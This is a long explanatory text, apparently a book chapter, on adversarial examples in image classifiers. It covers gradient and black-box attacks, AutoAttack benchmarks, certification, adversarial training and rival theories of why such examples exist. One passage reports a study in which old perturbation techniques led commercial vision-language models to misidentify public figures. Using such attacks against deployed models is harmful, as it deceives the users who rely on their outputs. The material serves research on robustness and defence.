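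You can't judge how robust a network is from whether a search against it seems to be running well. Durgule recorded the path of each search against networks trained in different ways. The rise in the loss and the steadiness of the slopes looked similar for two networks that differed substantially in robustness, but the number of steps before the label changed distinguished them.

### Searching without the weights

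Both methods need the gradient, and calculating it requires the network's weights. Someone who can only submit pictures and read the scores can search by trial and error, changing the picture, checking whether the score for the correct label has fallen, and keeping the change if it has. Evolutionary methods do this with a group of candidate pictures, and make each new group by varying the most successful members of the last one. Searching without gradients usually takes many more runs of the network, because one gradient calculation gives 150,528 slopes while one query gives only the scores for one picture. But it can still work on a network whose gradients are useless, because it doesn't use them.

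An adversarial example found for one network sometimes also fools another, even if the two networks have no training pictures in common. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by dividing the MNIST training digits into two halves and training a network of the same design on each. Perturbations calculated for the first network caused only 5.9% errors on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate on the second network rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused 2.7%. The direction of the perturbation apparently carried over quite well, but fooling the second network took a larger perturbation.

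Adversarial examples don't always transfer equally well in both directions. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one they had trained to resist their attack. Examples made for the resistant network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, but examples made for the ordinary network fooled the resistant one only 19.6% of the time.

### When a search finds nothing

Anyone who can run the network can easily check a successful search by giving it both pictures and seeing whether the labels differ. When a search fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed one. The linear classifier above shows how badly a search can miss.

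Researchers usually summarise such searches as robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which the search finds no adversarial example within the budget. This figure is an upper bound on the true share of safe pictures, because a better search might find adversarial examples that the first one missed.

*RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small demonstration with 50 CIFAR-10 photographs and a budget of 8/255. The network labelled 46 of them correctly. A simple PGD search found no adversarial example for 29 of those, giving a robust accuracy of 58%. An improved version of PGD reduced the 29 to 27, and a second improved version, which used a different loss, found an adversarial example for one more, lowering robust accuracy to 52%. The network was the same throughout, so the drop from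 58% to 52% came entirely from better searching.

### Defences that fell to better searches

Weak searches have made many defences look stronger than they were. A common problem is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the slopes useless to the search without moving the decision boundary further away. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a value then usually has no effect, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change may still push several values to the next level and flip the label.

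Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make testing more reliable. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes its four parts. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, one of which is designed to produce particular wrong labels. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help the attack, so it doesn't need gradients. The settings are the same for every network, which makes it harder for researchers to choose, intentionally or not, an attack that suits their own defence.

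AutoAttack often lowered the robust accuracy that papers had reported. For one 2020 network, the figure fell from 58% to 53.42%. Other defences fell much further. Four in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking have a robust accuracy below 2%, and two of those had appeared at leading conferences.

AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples too, so RobustBench also records the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has established for each network:

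| Defence | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known | What the better search did |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 18.50% | 7.40% | Restarted Square Attack 30 times, and ran PGD as well |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 71.28% | 64.20% | Added examples transferred from the network that the defence builds on |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 75.28% | 73.10% | Used approximate slopes for the component that the defence adds |

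The last two defences modify networks that were already robust, and RobustBench also lists the original networks. The original behind Stable Neural ODE has a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and the defence seemed to add almost five points. After the better search, the defended network's robust accuracy was more than two points below the original's. MeanSparse seemed to add 1.6 points to a network at 73.71%, but after the better search it was also slightly below its original. In both cases, the whole apparent improvement came from adversarial examples that AutoAttack had failed to find.

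Corrections like these take time to spread. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with the old figure of 75.28%.

Croce and colleagues try to limit the problem by restricting which defences they accept. A network must generally have non-zero gradients, and it must not use randomness to produce its output or solve an optimisation problem each time it labels a picture. They say that defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based searches harder, although there are exceptions with a mathematical guarantee.

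### Certification

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change a picture's label, including perturbations nobody has tried. Counting the test pictures that a network labels correctly and that have a certificate gives a lower bound on the network's true robustness.

The linear classifier is simple enough to certify by hand, without a search. With a budget of 1/255, the largest possible shift in the score is 150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59. The score starts at 0.6, so it stays positive and the label cannot change. With a budget of 2/255, an adversarial example exists. The limit of safety for this picture therefore lies between these two budgets.

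Szegedy and colleagues had already described a way to extend this reasoning to deep networks. They calculated the largest factor by which each layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If L is the product of these factors, a perturbation r can change the network's output by at most L‖r‖. A small enough L rules out adversarial examples.

For AlexNet, the factors for the eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is almost 800,000. Shifting every value in a GoogLeNet-sized picture by 4/255 produces a change with a Euclidean norm of about 6.1, so the bound would allow the outputs to move by nearly five million, which is too much to rule out adversarial examples. The bound doesn't prove that AlexNet has them either, because it assumes that every layer magnifies the difference as much as it can, and a real perturbation may not achieve this in all eight layers at once.

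Later methods calculate tighter bounds and train the network so that the bounds stay small. RobustBench includes a CIFAR-10 network from 2020 that has a certificate for 32.24% of test pictures at 8/255, while its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures, which leaves only about 40 of the 10,000 test pictures in doubt. But the network labels just 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 94.78% for an ordinary network, so it is a bad classifier for most purposes.

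### Training on adversarial examples

Most of the networks at the top of these rankings get their robustness from adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version on MNIST and found that it reduced errors on ordinary digits. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical with a method fast enough to produce new adversarial examples throughout training. When they gave equal weight to the loss on the original picture and the loss on its altered copy, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

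They also tried training with noise that randomly moved each value up or down by the full budget. The resulting network still mislabelled 86.2% of the adversarial examples. Training with random noise is about as ineffective as testing with it, for the same reason.

The 17.9% was only the error rate under a one-step attack, so it says little about how the network would have done against a stronger search. Madry and colleagues used PGD in training instead. They looked for weights θ that would

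minimise the average, over training pictures, of max J(θ, x + r, y) for ‖r‖ ≤ ε in the maximum norm.

At each training step, PGD searches for the perturbation of each picture that raises the loss the most, and the optimizer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. This takes a lot of compute because each search has several steps of its own.

On RobustBench, their CIFAR-10 network classifies 87.14% of ordinary pictures correctly and 44.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and nobody has since recorded a lower figure for it under attack. The leading network in April 2026, trained with an extra 300 million synthetic pictures, scored 93.68% and 73.71%. That is a large improvement over six years, but AutoAttack still finds an adversarial example for about one in five of the pictures that the leading network gets right.

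### Current figures for photographs

Progress on ImageNet has been slower, even though the usual budget there is only 4/255. In May 2026, the leader in the ranking by Croce and colleagues was a Swin-L, a large network that uses self-attention. It labelled 78.62% of ordinary photographs correctly and had a robust accuracy of 59.68%. Another Swin-L was just behind, with 78.92% and 59.56%. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels 76.52% of the photographs correctly, but its robust accuracy is zero.

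*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives slightly better figures for the second of these Swin-L networks, 79.7% and 62.3%. They come from a sample of 1,000 photographs, whereas the standard ImageNet test on RobustBench uses 5,000, so at least part of the difference is probably due to chance. The ranking also leaves out some much larger networks, trained on web-scale image collections, that have reached about 71%.

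Making a classifier robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary versions of the same designs, and the robust ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. Only one was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 points. Papers on robust models rarely report this comparison, so a reader who sees an accuracy of 73% may not realise that the same design could have reached 82%.

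Resistance to small perturbations also doesn't carry over to every other kind of change. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, and three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog seems to be an unusually bad case for them, because adversarial training helps on average across a standard set of corruptions such as noise and blur.

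### Do robust models see what people see?

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested whether a network that gives a picture the same label after a slight change also divides pictures into categories more or less as people do. The test used pictures designed to make two robust classifiers disagree.

The researchers used an evolutionary search to control BigGAN, a program that generates pictures. They searched for pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers would confidently label differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Four classifiers gave six pairs, and the researchers made three pictures for each pair and each of 56 combinations of labels, or 1,008 pictures in total. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, giving ten judgments per picture.

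A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other nine people who saw the same picture about 86% of the time. Each of the four classifiers was tested on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They did no better on the pictures where all ten people had agreed.

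The two classifiers always disagreed about these pictures, so whenever one matched a person's choice, the other did not, and their average had to be 50%. One of the four could still have matched people's choices much more often than the others. When the researchers simulated choices that followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier matched between 85.5% and 87.9% of them. None of the four came close to this with people's actual choices.

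Seventeen other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures give a fairer estimate of the typical gap. On average, they matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. So part of the failure was specific to the classifiers the search targeted, but there was still a substantial gap for classifiers it didn't target. The more robust of the 17 showed no sign of agreeing better with people.

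This is consistent with the robust accuracy figures, because the generated pictures aren't within 4/255 of any original photograph and so aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its label constant in a small region around each training picture, but gives it no direct guidance about where the boundaries between categories should be outside those regions.

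### Models in everyday use

Adversarial examples also affect large vision-language models. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to attack two open-weight models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, and both became worse at answering questions about pictures. Llama was less accurate to begin with but lost less accuracy under attack.

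Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) that techniques more than a decade old still mislead commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attacks on six models, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the model and task.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues used 90 altered photographs of ten public figures. Four models failed to name the person in 84% to 96% of cases. They gave the wrong name that the attack was designed to produce in 22% (Gemini) to 54% (Grok) of cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 refuse to identify people in pictures, so the team left them out of this test. The researchers deliberately didn't develop a better attack, and they regard their success rates as lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve.

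## Why adversarial pairs exist

A search for an adversarial pair can show that small steps along certain slopes change a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon", but it doesn't explain why a network that recognises pandas well has such slopes. Researchers have proposed many explanations since 2013 and have not settled on one. The best-known explanations concern how small effects add up in a network, patterns in photographs that people don't use, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and the way networks store what they have learned. Each gives a different reason why the network labelled the two pandas differently.

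### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial pairs exist because deep networks behave much like linear classifiers over short distances. Engineers build networks mostly from parts that respond linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Tiny changes to an image can therefore add up to a large change in the score, as they did for the linear classifier in the previous section, where 150,528 of them all pushed the score in the same direction. Researchers had first guessed that the cause was the complexity of deep networks, whose contorted functions might produce wrong labels in tiny pockets scattered among the correctly labelled pictures.

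They tested this by gradually changing an image of a handwritten 4 in the direction of the attack. The network's scores for the ten digits changed almost linearly, and once the label became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of further changes. If the errors were confined to tiny regions, the label would have switched back and forth.

The linear explanation also predicts that different models will make the same mistakes, because each should resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern. When the linear classifier and the deep network were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the deep network, the figure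 was 54.3%. The linear explanation predicts lower agreement for the RBF network, but 54.3% is still far above the 11% expected from guessing among nine wrong digits. The team attributed this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, and acknowledged that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

The attack made the RBF network mislabel 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and the team couldn't train deeper versions that were both accurate and resistant.

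Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the linear argument unconvincing. They described classes of images on which linear models have no adversarial examples, so linearity in a high-dimensional space isn't sufficient to produce them. They also pointed out that the perturbations that fool a linear classifier on 3s and 7s look very different from the one that fooled GoogLeNet. Linearity doesn't fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks either. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that if it did, PGD would have no advantage over the one-step method, but PGD works better.

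Tanay and Griffin's alternative is that the decision boundary is tilted. Suppose a classifier uses two measurements of a picture. The coarse one is +1 for pandas and −1 for gibbons. The fine one hardly varies, staying within 0.01 of zero for both animals, and has nothing to do with which animal it is. A sensible classifier would use only the coarse measurement. But a classifier with the score

coarse + 50 × fine

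also gets every picture right, because the second term never exceeds 0.5. Training on these pictures gives little reason to prefer one classifier to the other. To fool the sensible one, an attacker has to move the coarse measurement by more than 1. To fool the tilted one, it is enough to lower the fine measurement of a typical panda by slightly more than 0.02.

There are thousands of directions in which real photographs hardly vary, such as fine checkerboard patterns, so a boundary can tilt in many ways. Tanay and Griffin see the tilt as a form of overfitting, where a model fits accidents of its training data. In their account, strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) reduces the tilt, and weak regularisation allows strong adversarial examples. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjecture that adversarial training works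 by removing the tilt.

If Goodfellow and colleagues are right, the network labeled the image "gibbon" because many changes each raised the gibbon score slightly, and together they raised it enough. That explanation would be accurate, but no single change made much difference, and the sum would look equally arbitrary for any other wrong label. If Tanay and Griffin are right, the network also gave weight to something that should have had none.

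### Patterns that people don't use

The fine measurement may deserve its weight, though. Change the example so that both measurements vary at random around an average that depends on the animal. For the coarse one, the averages are +1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 1. For the fine one, the averages are +0.01 and −0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The two are now equally informative, since each average is one standard deviation from zero. If they vary independently, the most accurate classifier uses the score

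coarse + 100 × fine.

The classifier is right about 92% of the time, compared with 84% for one that uses only the coarse measurement. But its score for an average panda is 2, so lowering the fine measurement by slightly more than 0.02 makes it classify the panda as a gibbon. It is as fragile as the tilted classifier, even though it is not overfitted.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real photographs contain many measurements of this kind. For a problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, so that E[y·f(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker applies the worst perturbation within the budget to each picture. A useful feature that fails this second test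 is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a model from using such features.

To test whether they exist, the team built training sets that look mislabelled. For example, they perturbed a picture of a dog slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the results and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

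One version of the experiment picked the new class for each picture at random, and the other used a fixed rule, which might relabel every dog as "cat". The fixed rule is the harsher test because a network that learned from the visible content would learn to call dogs "cat" and then get real dogs wrong.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs from a restricted ImageNet |
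|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and given its label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class set by a fixed rule and given its label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Under the fixed rule, the new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing, even though everything a person could see in its training pictures would have led it to the wrong answer. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

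This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar faint patterns, so a perturbation that imitates one can fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures and found that the designs that learned most from them were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

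### Replies to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of features that people use, such as a cat's outline. Goh found that these robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. This weakens the result but doesn't overturn it, since most of the accuracy remains unexplained. The fixed-rule version is also less open to this objection, because its visible features point strongly to the wrong class.

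*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that some adversarial examples don't arise from predictive features. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network trained on the perturbed images does not learn to classify ordinary photographs. These perturbations exploit a fault in one classifier and contain no useful information about the class they make it predict. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that adversarial examples can arise from predictive features.

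The most serious challenge came from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), who tested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classification. They made one set of pictures with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones, then trained networks on each set in four ways. One was standard training with labels. In the other three, the network first learned without labels, by matching two altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. The team then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on ordinary pictures.

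On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79.1% of the ordinary accuracy under all four training methods. The non-robust features did well when training used labels but fell to 30.7% under the worst method. Adversarial examples transferred well between models of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between models trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training method.

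They also retested a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which ordinary training on images stripped of non-robust features had seemed to produce a robust classifier. In one of the tests with labels, robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 was only 12.37%. Removing non-robust features from the data evidently leaves most of the vulnerability in place, which suggests that some of it comes from the model.

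The results on training methods are harder to interpret. Learning a faint pattern that distinguishes cats from dogs does little to help a network fill in missing patches, even if the pattern is a good clue to the label. Li and colleagues have shown that these features are useful for fewer tasks than shapes and colours are, but not that they fail to predict the label. The 43.7% result is good evidence that they do predict it.

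A feature can predict the labels of test photographs without being evidence of anything about the objects in them, because test photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs. Suppose that most of the gibbon pictures in a collection came from one zoo, whose camera leaves a faint grid in every image. The grid would predict "gibbon" very well on the test set, even though it has nothing to do with gibbons. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a philosophical paper from 2020, examines the related question of whether the features classifiers use are real aspects of the world, and calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning.

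If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the reason for the panda's new label, "gibbon", seems much more ordinary: the altered picture contained a pattern that usually appears in pictures of gibbons. But nobody can point to the pattern in a way that another person could check by looking.

### Spaces with too many dimensions

The geometric explanations start from a general property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. A region that takes up even a small share of such a space is often close to almost every point in it.

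Suppose data is spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions, and a classifier is wrong only on a round cap covering 1% of that surface. About 99% of all points then lie within 0.012 of the cap, so a classifier can be 99% accurate on such data and still have an adversarial example close to almost every point. An error region of any other shape with the same area would have at least as many points close to it. Gilmer and other researchers used a problem of this kind in 2018, with one class on a sphere and the other on a larger sphere around it.

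A result by Shafahi and other researchers, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate with a correction, applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes. It places the pictures of class i in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1, and assumes that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. A random picture from the class is then either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of a picture with another label, with a probability of at least

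1 − Uᵢ · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

Uᵢ is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. For a class spread evenly over the cube, Uᵢ is 1, and the formula gives 99.3% at ε = 1. In a GoogLeNet-sized picture, a Euclidean distance of 1 is a typical change per pixel value of about two-thirds of one step on the 255-step scale.

If this applied to photographs, it would also apply to people, because their labels divide up the cube too. Nearly every panda picture would have a neighbour that people would not call a panda, even though the two differed by less than one step per pixel value. The experiments on human perception do not show this, so the assumption about density must be badly wrong for photographs.

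Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how wrong it is by estimating the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that would hold all the pictures of one class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96 × 96 pixels, the box for an average class takes up about one part in 10^34,900 of the cube's volume. A class this small has an enormous Uᵢ, so the formula gives a probability below zero, which is uninformative. The theory therefore does not settle whether a robust classifier for photographs could exist. It probably could if the classes are also far enough apart, but that is very hard to check.

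To test what happens in practice, the same team shrank the pictures in three collections to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks of four designs, each with either no defence or one of three defences. For each size, they measured the change needed to fool the most resistant network on 90% of the pictures it got right. The mean squared change per value fell as the pictures got larger, by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for identifying which AI generator made a picture.

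For the food photographs, the typical change to a value fell from about 4.5 steps to about 1.9. The total Euclidean length of the perturbation rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 because there were 39 times as many values to change. "Easier to fool" here means that each value has to change less. The effect is real, because enlarging the old perturbation along with the picture would have kept the change per value the same. But the linear explanation predicts much the same trend, so the experiment doesn't favour the geometric one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the photographs or the design of the networks.

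### Networks that have learned nothing

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a network can be fragile without training. The theorem covers convolutional networks with random weights that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of a single output. With at least 95% probability, one gradient step of a fixed length flips the sign, however large the input. For most inputs, the step's length is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values, so the whole perturbation is about as large as a single typical pixel value.

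The proof relies on three bounds that hold with high probability. The output is at most some constant a, the slope is at least some constant C, and the slope changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. If the input moves downhill for that distance, the slope stays at least 2C/3, so the output falls by at least 4a/3. That is more than a, so the output changes sign. This makes precise the suggestion by Goodfellow and colleagues that a network is close enough to linear for small changes to the input to add up.

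The proof requires a fixed number of layers, layers that don't widen too quickly, and smooth activation functions. It therefore doesn't cover the common ReLU function, which has a sharp corner at zero. A random network also has no correct labels, so its "adversarial examples" are only nearby inputs with different outputs. Training might remove this fragility, though experience suggests that ordinary training does not.

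### How much of the space is "cat"?

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as all inputs that it classifies as a cat with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence exceeds that threshold. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting "cats" look like noise.

They then estimated how many dimensions the region has. One measure, the participation ratio, is based on the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their main directions:

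(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the participation ratio is 3. For the ordinary network's region it was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues instead contrast the 3,060 with about 20 dimensions for natural images, but that 20 comes from a second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. By that measure, the network's region has at least 500 dimensions. On ImageNet, the participation ratio is more than 130,000 for the network's region and about 20 for natural images.

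A region with so many dimensions lies close to a typical point in the space. In a simplified model where the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, the expected squared distance from a random point to the region is roughly (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. In a simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a region with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. The squared distance between two random points in that space is about 512.

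The team tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness and confirmed two predictions, that more robust networks have regions with fewer dimensions and that regions with fewer dimensions lie further from a random point. The most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio, and most of their samples were unrecognisable. For a few classes with unusually few dimensions, between 80 and 140, the samples looked like a horse, a dog and a deer.

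These are only correlations, since nobody reduced the number of dimensions directly to see whether robustness followed, and adversarial training could easily produce both fewer dimensions and more robustness. The method may also create part of the correlation. If a network is easy to fool, the search needs only a tiny step from the starting noise, so the samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. A high number of dimensions would then be another symptom of being easy to fool. The 90% confidence threshold may also matter, because ordinary networks often exceed it on real photographs, while robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident when they are right. The samples from robust networks therefore come from a more extreme part of their confidence range.

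In the geometric explanation, the network called the second panda a gibbon because its region for "gibbon" passes close to every picture. The same explanation would work equally well for "ostrich" or "race car", and it includes nothing specific to this panda.

### Features that share space

Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each feature, such as "fur" or "stripes", as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. It can store many more features if it lets the directions overlap, which works well as long as only a few features are active at a time. This is called superposition. The reading for feature j is then

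aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i,

where aⱼ is how active feature j really is and vⱼ · vᵢ is the overlap between two directions of length 1. In an ordinary picture the sum is small. But suppose that "gibbon face" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, and an attacker raises each of those by 0.2. The reading for "gibbon face" goes up by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as if a gibbon were fully in view.

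Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this first on toy networks that compress 100 made-up features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. These networks represent more features when most features are usually absent. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition generally had larger reconstruction errors under attack. The exception was a dip in error where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

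Gorton and Lewis also varied robustness to see whether superposition would change. Adversarial training reduced the number of features that the toy networks stored per unit. In the examples they compared, the average overlap was about half as large with adversarial training. Because they had intervened on both superposition and robustness, they could claim that each affects the other, at least in toy networks. Some of the trained networks were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

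In ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could vary robustness but not superposition, which nobody knows how to control or directly measure in a real network. They fitted sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, to versions of ResNet18 that had received different amounts of adversarial training. The more robust the network, the more accurate the reconstruction. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks ignore fine detail, which could make their activations simpler to rebuild however the features are arranged. Either way, the experiment shows that robustness affects an indirect measure of superposition, but not that superposition makes ResNet18 vulnerable.

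In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues designed a toy task that is closer to classification. Each input contains separate amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total, so the researchers can recalculate it after any perturbation without needing people to judge it. The network has to pass the evidence through fewer dimensions than there are classes.

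With 90 classes and 30 dimensions, the perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the best perturbation calculated from the overlaps, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored 0. With six classes and two dimensions, the similarity was 0.97. A close match is expected because the toy network is linear, so the calculated optimum is the gradient that PGD follows. The success of the attacks is more informative. A network that kept the classes separate would change its answer only when the evidence favoured another class, but this one changed its answer when the correct label had stayed the same. Superposition is therefore sufficient to create adversarial examples.

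Stevinson and colleagues state that superposition isn't necessary for adversarial examples to exist. They also found that attacks transferred between toy networks 5% to 98% of the time, depending on how similar the networks' arrangements of features were. In image classifiers with an added narrow layer, successful attacks had the structure predicted from the overlaps between features.

The "gibbon" label would then come from a kind of crosstalk. The network would have weakly detected many features unrelated to gibbons, and the way it stores features would have made them add up to "gibbon."

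### Defect or evidence?

Most of these explanations can be true together. Superposition is one way many small effects can add up, and faint predictive patterns are one reason a decision boundary can tilt. A network that counts thousands of such patterns towards "cat" will also assign a vast region of input space to "cat", because almost any noise can be altered slightly to contain enough of them.

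Researchers disagree about whether the perturbation contains information about the new class. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it does, and their mislabelled training sets are the best test of the question so far. If perturbations only exploited faults peculiar to one network, another network could not have learned from them to recognise real cats. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in their own right, but they don't test this possible account. Daniely and Mehalel's random networks are fragile despite having learned no patterns, so predictive patterns can't be the only cause of fragility.

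Under the linear, geometric and superposition accounts, the different label is a malfunction. The network responds too strongly to tiny changes, confidently labels inputs that don't resemble anything, or mistakes one feature for another. Goodfellow and colleagues compare such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on ordinary inputs but fail on unusual ones.

Ilyas and colleagues place less blame on the network. They call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people decided that the faint patterns shouldn't count. But in an adversarial pair the new label is still wrong. The patterns are good evidence in general, and the network has read them correctly, but somebody has added them to the image, like a fingerprint planted to implicate an innocent suspect. We might still criticise a network that relied entirely on evidence that is so easy to plant.

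If the pattern is an artefact, like the grid from the zoo's camera, the network is relying on a real regularity in the collection of photographs that has nothing to do with gibbons. It will do well only while the zoo keeps using that camera. Whether that is a defect depends on what the classifier is for.

None of these experiments can establish what caused a particular pair. The accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues report reflect whole training sets, and Nakkiran showed that a pair can also come from a fault with no useful pattern behind it. A person couldn't tell the two kinds of pair apart by looking at them.

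## Whether an adversarial example is a counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed a model's decision. It doesn't require knowing what inside the network produced the decision, which nobody can yet say for a particular altered panda labeled "gibbon". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that companies give such explanations to people affected by automated decisions, whether or not the law requires it.

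In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and says it would have lent to her if she earned £45,000. This should help her understand something about why the bank refused, contest the decision if the bank has her income wrong, and know what to change before applying again.

The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "if S had happened, Q would have happened" is true when Q happens in the closest possible world where S does. Freiesleben (2020) notes in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that Lewis himself saw the vague notion of closeness as the account's weakness. For a loan decision, the possible worlds are different ways of filling in the application form, and someone has to choose how to measure the distance between two forms.

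The choice of distance measure can change the explanation. Suppose a bank takes an applicant's income in thousands of pounds, subtracts five for each open loan, and lends if the result is at least 30. An applicant with £30,000 and three open loans scores 15. To qualify, she could earn £15,000 more or pay off all three loans. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, and add up the results. If that deviation is £10,000 for income and one for loans, the raise has a distance of 1.5 and paying off the loans has a distance of 3, so the explanation mentions only income. With straight-line distance on the same scales, the nearest change would be £12,000 more income and 0.6 fewer loans, which is impossible because the number of loans must be whole.

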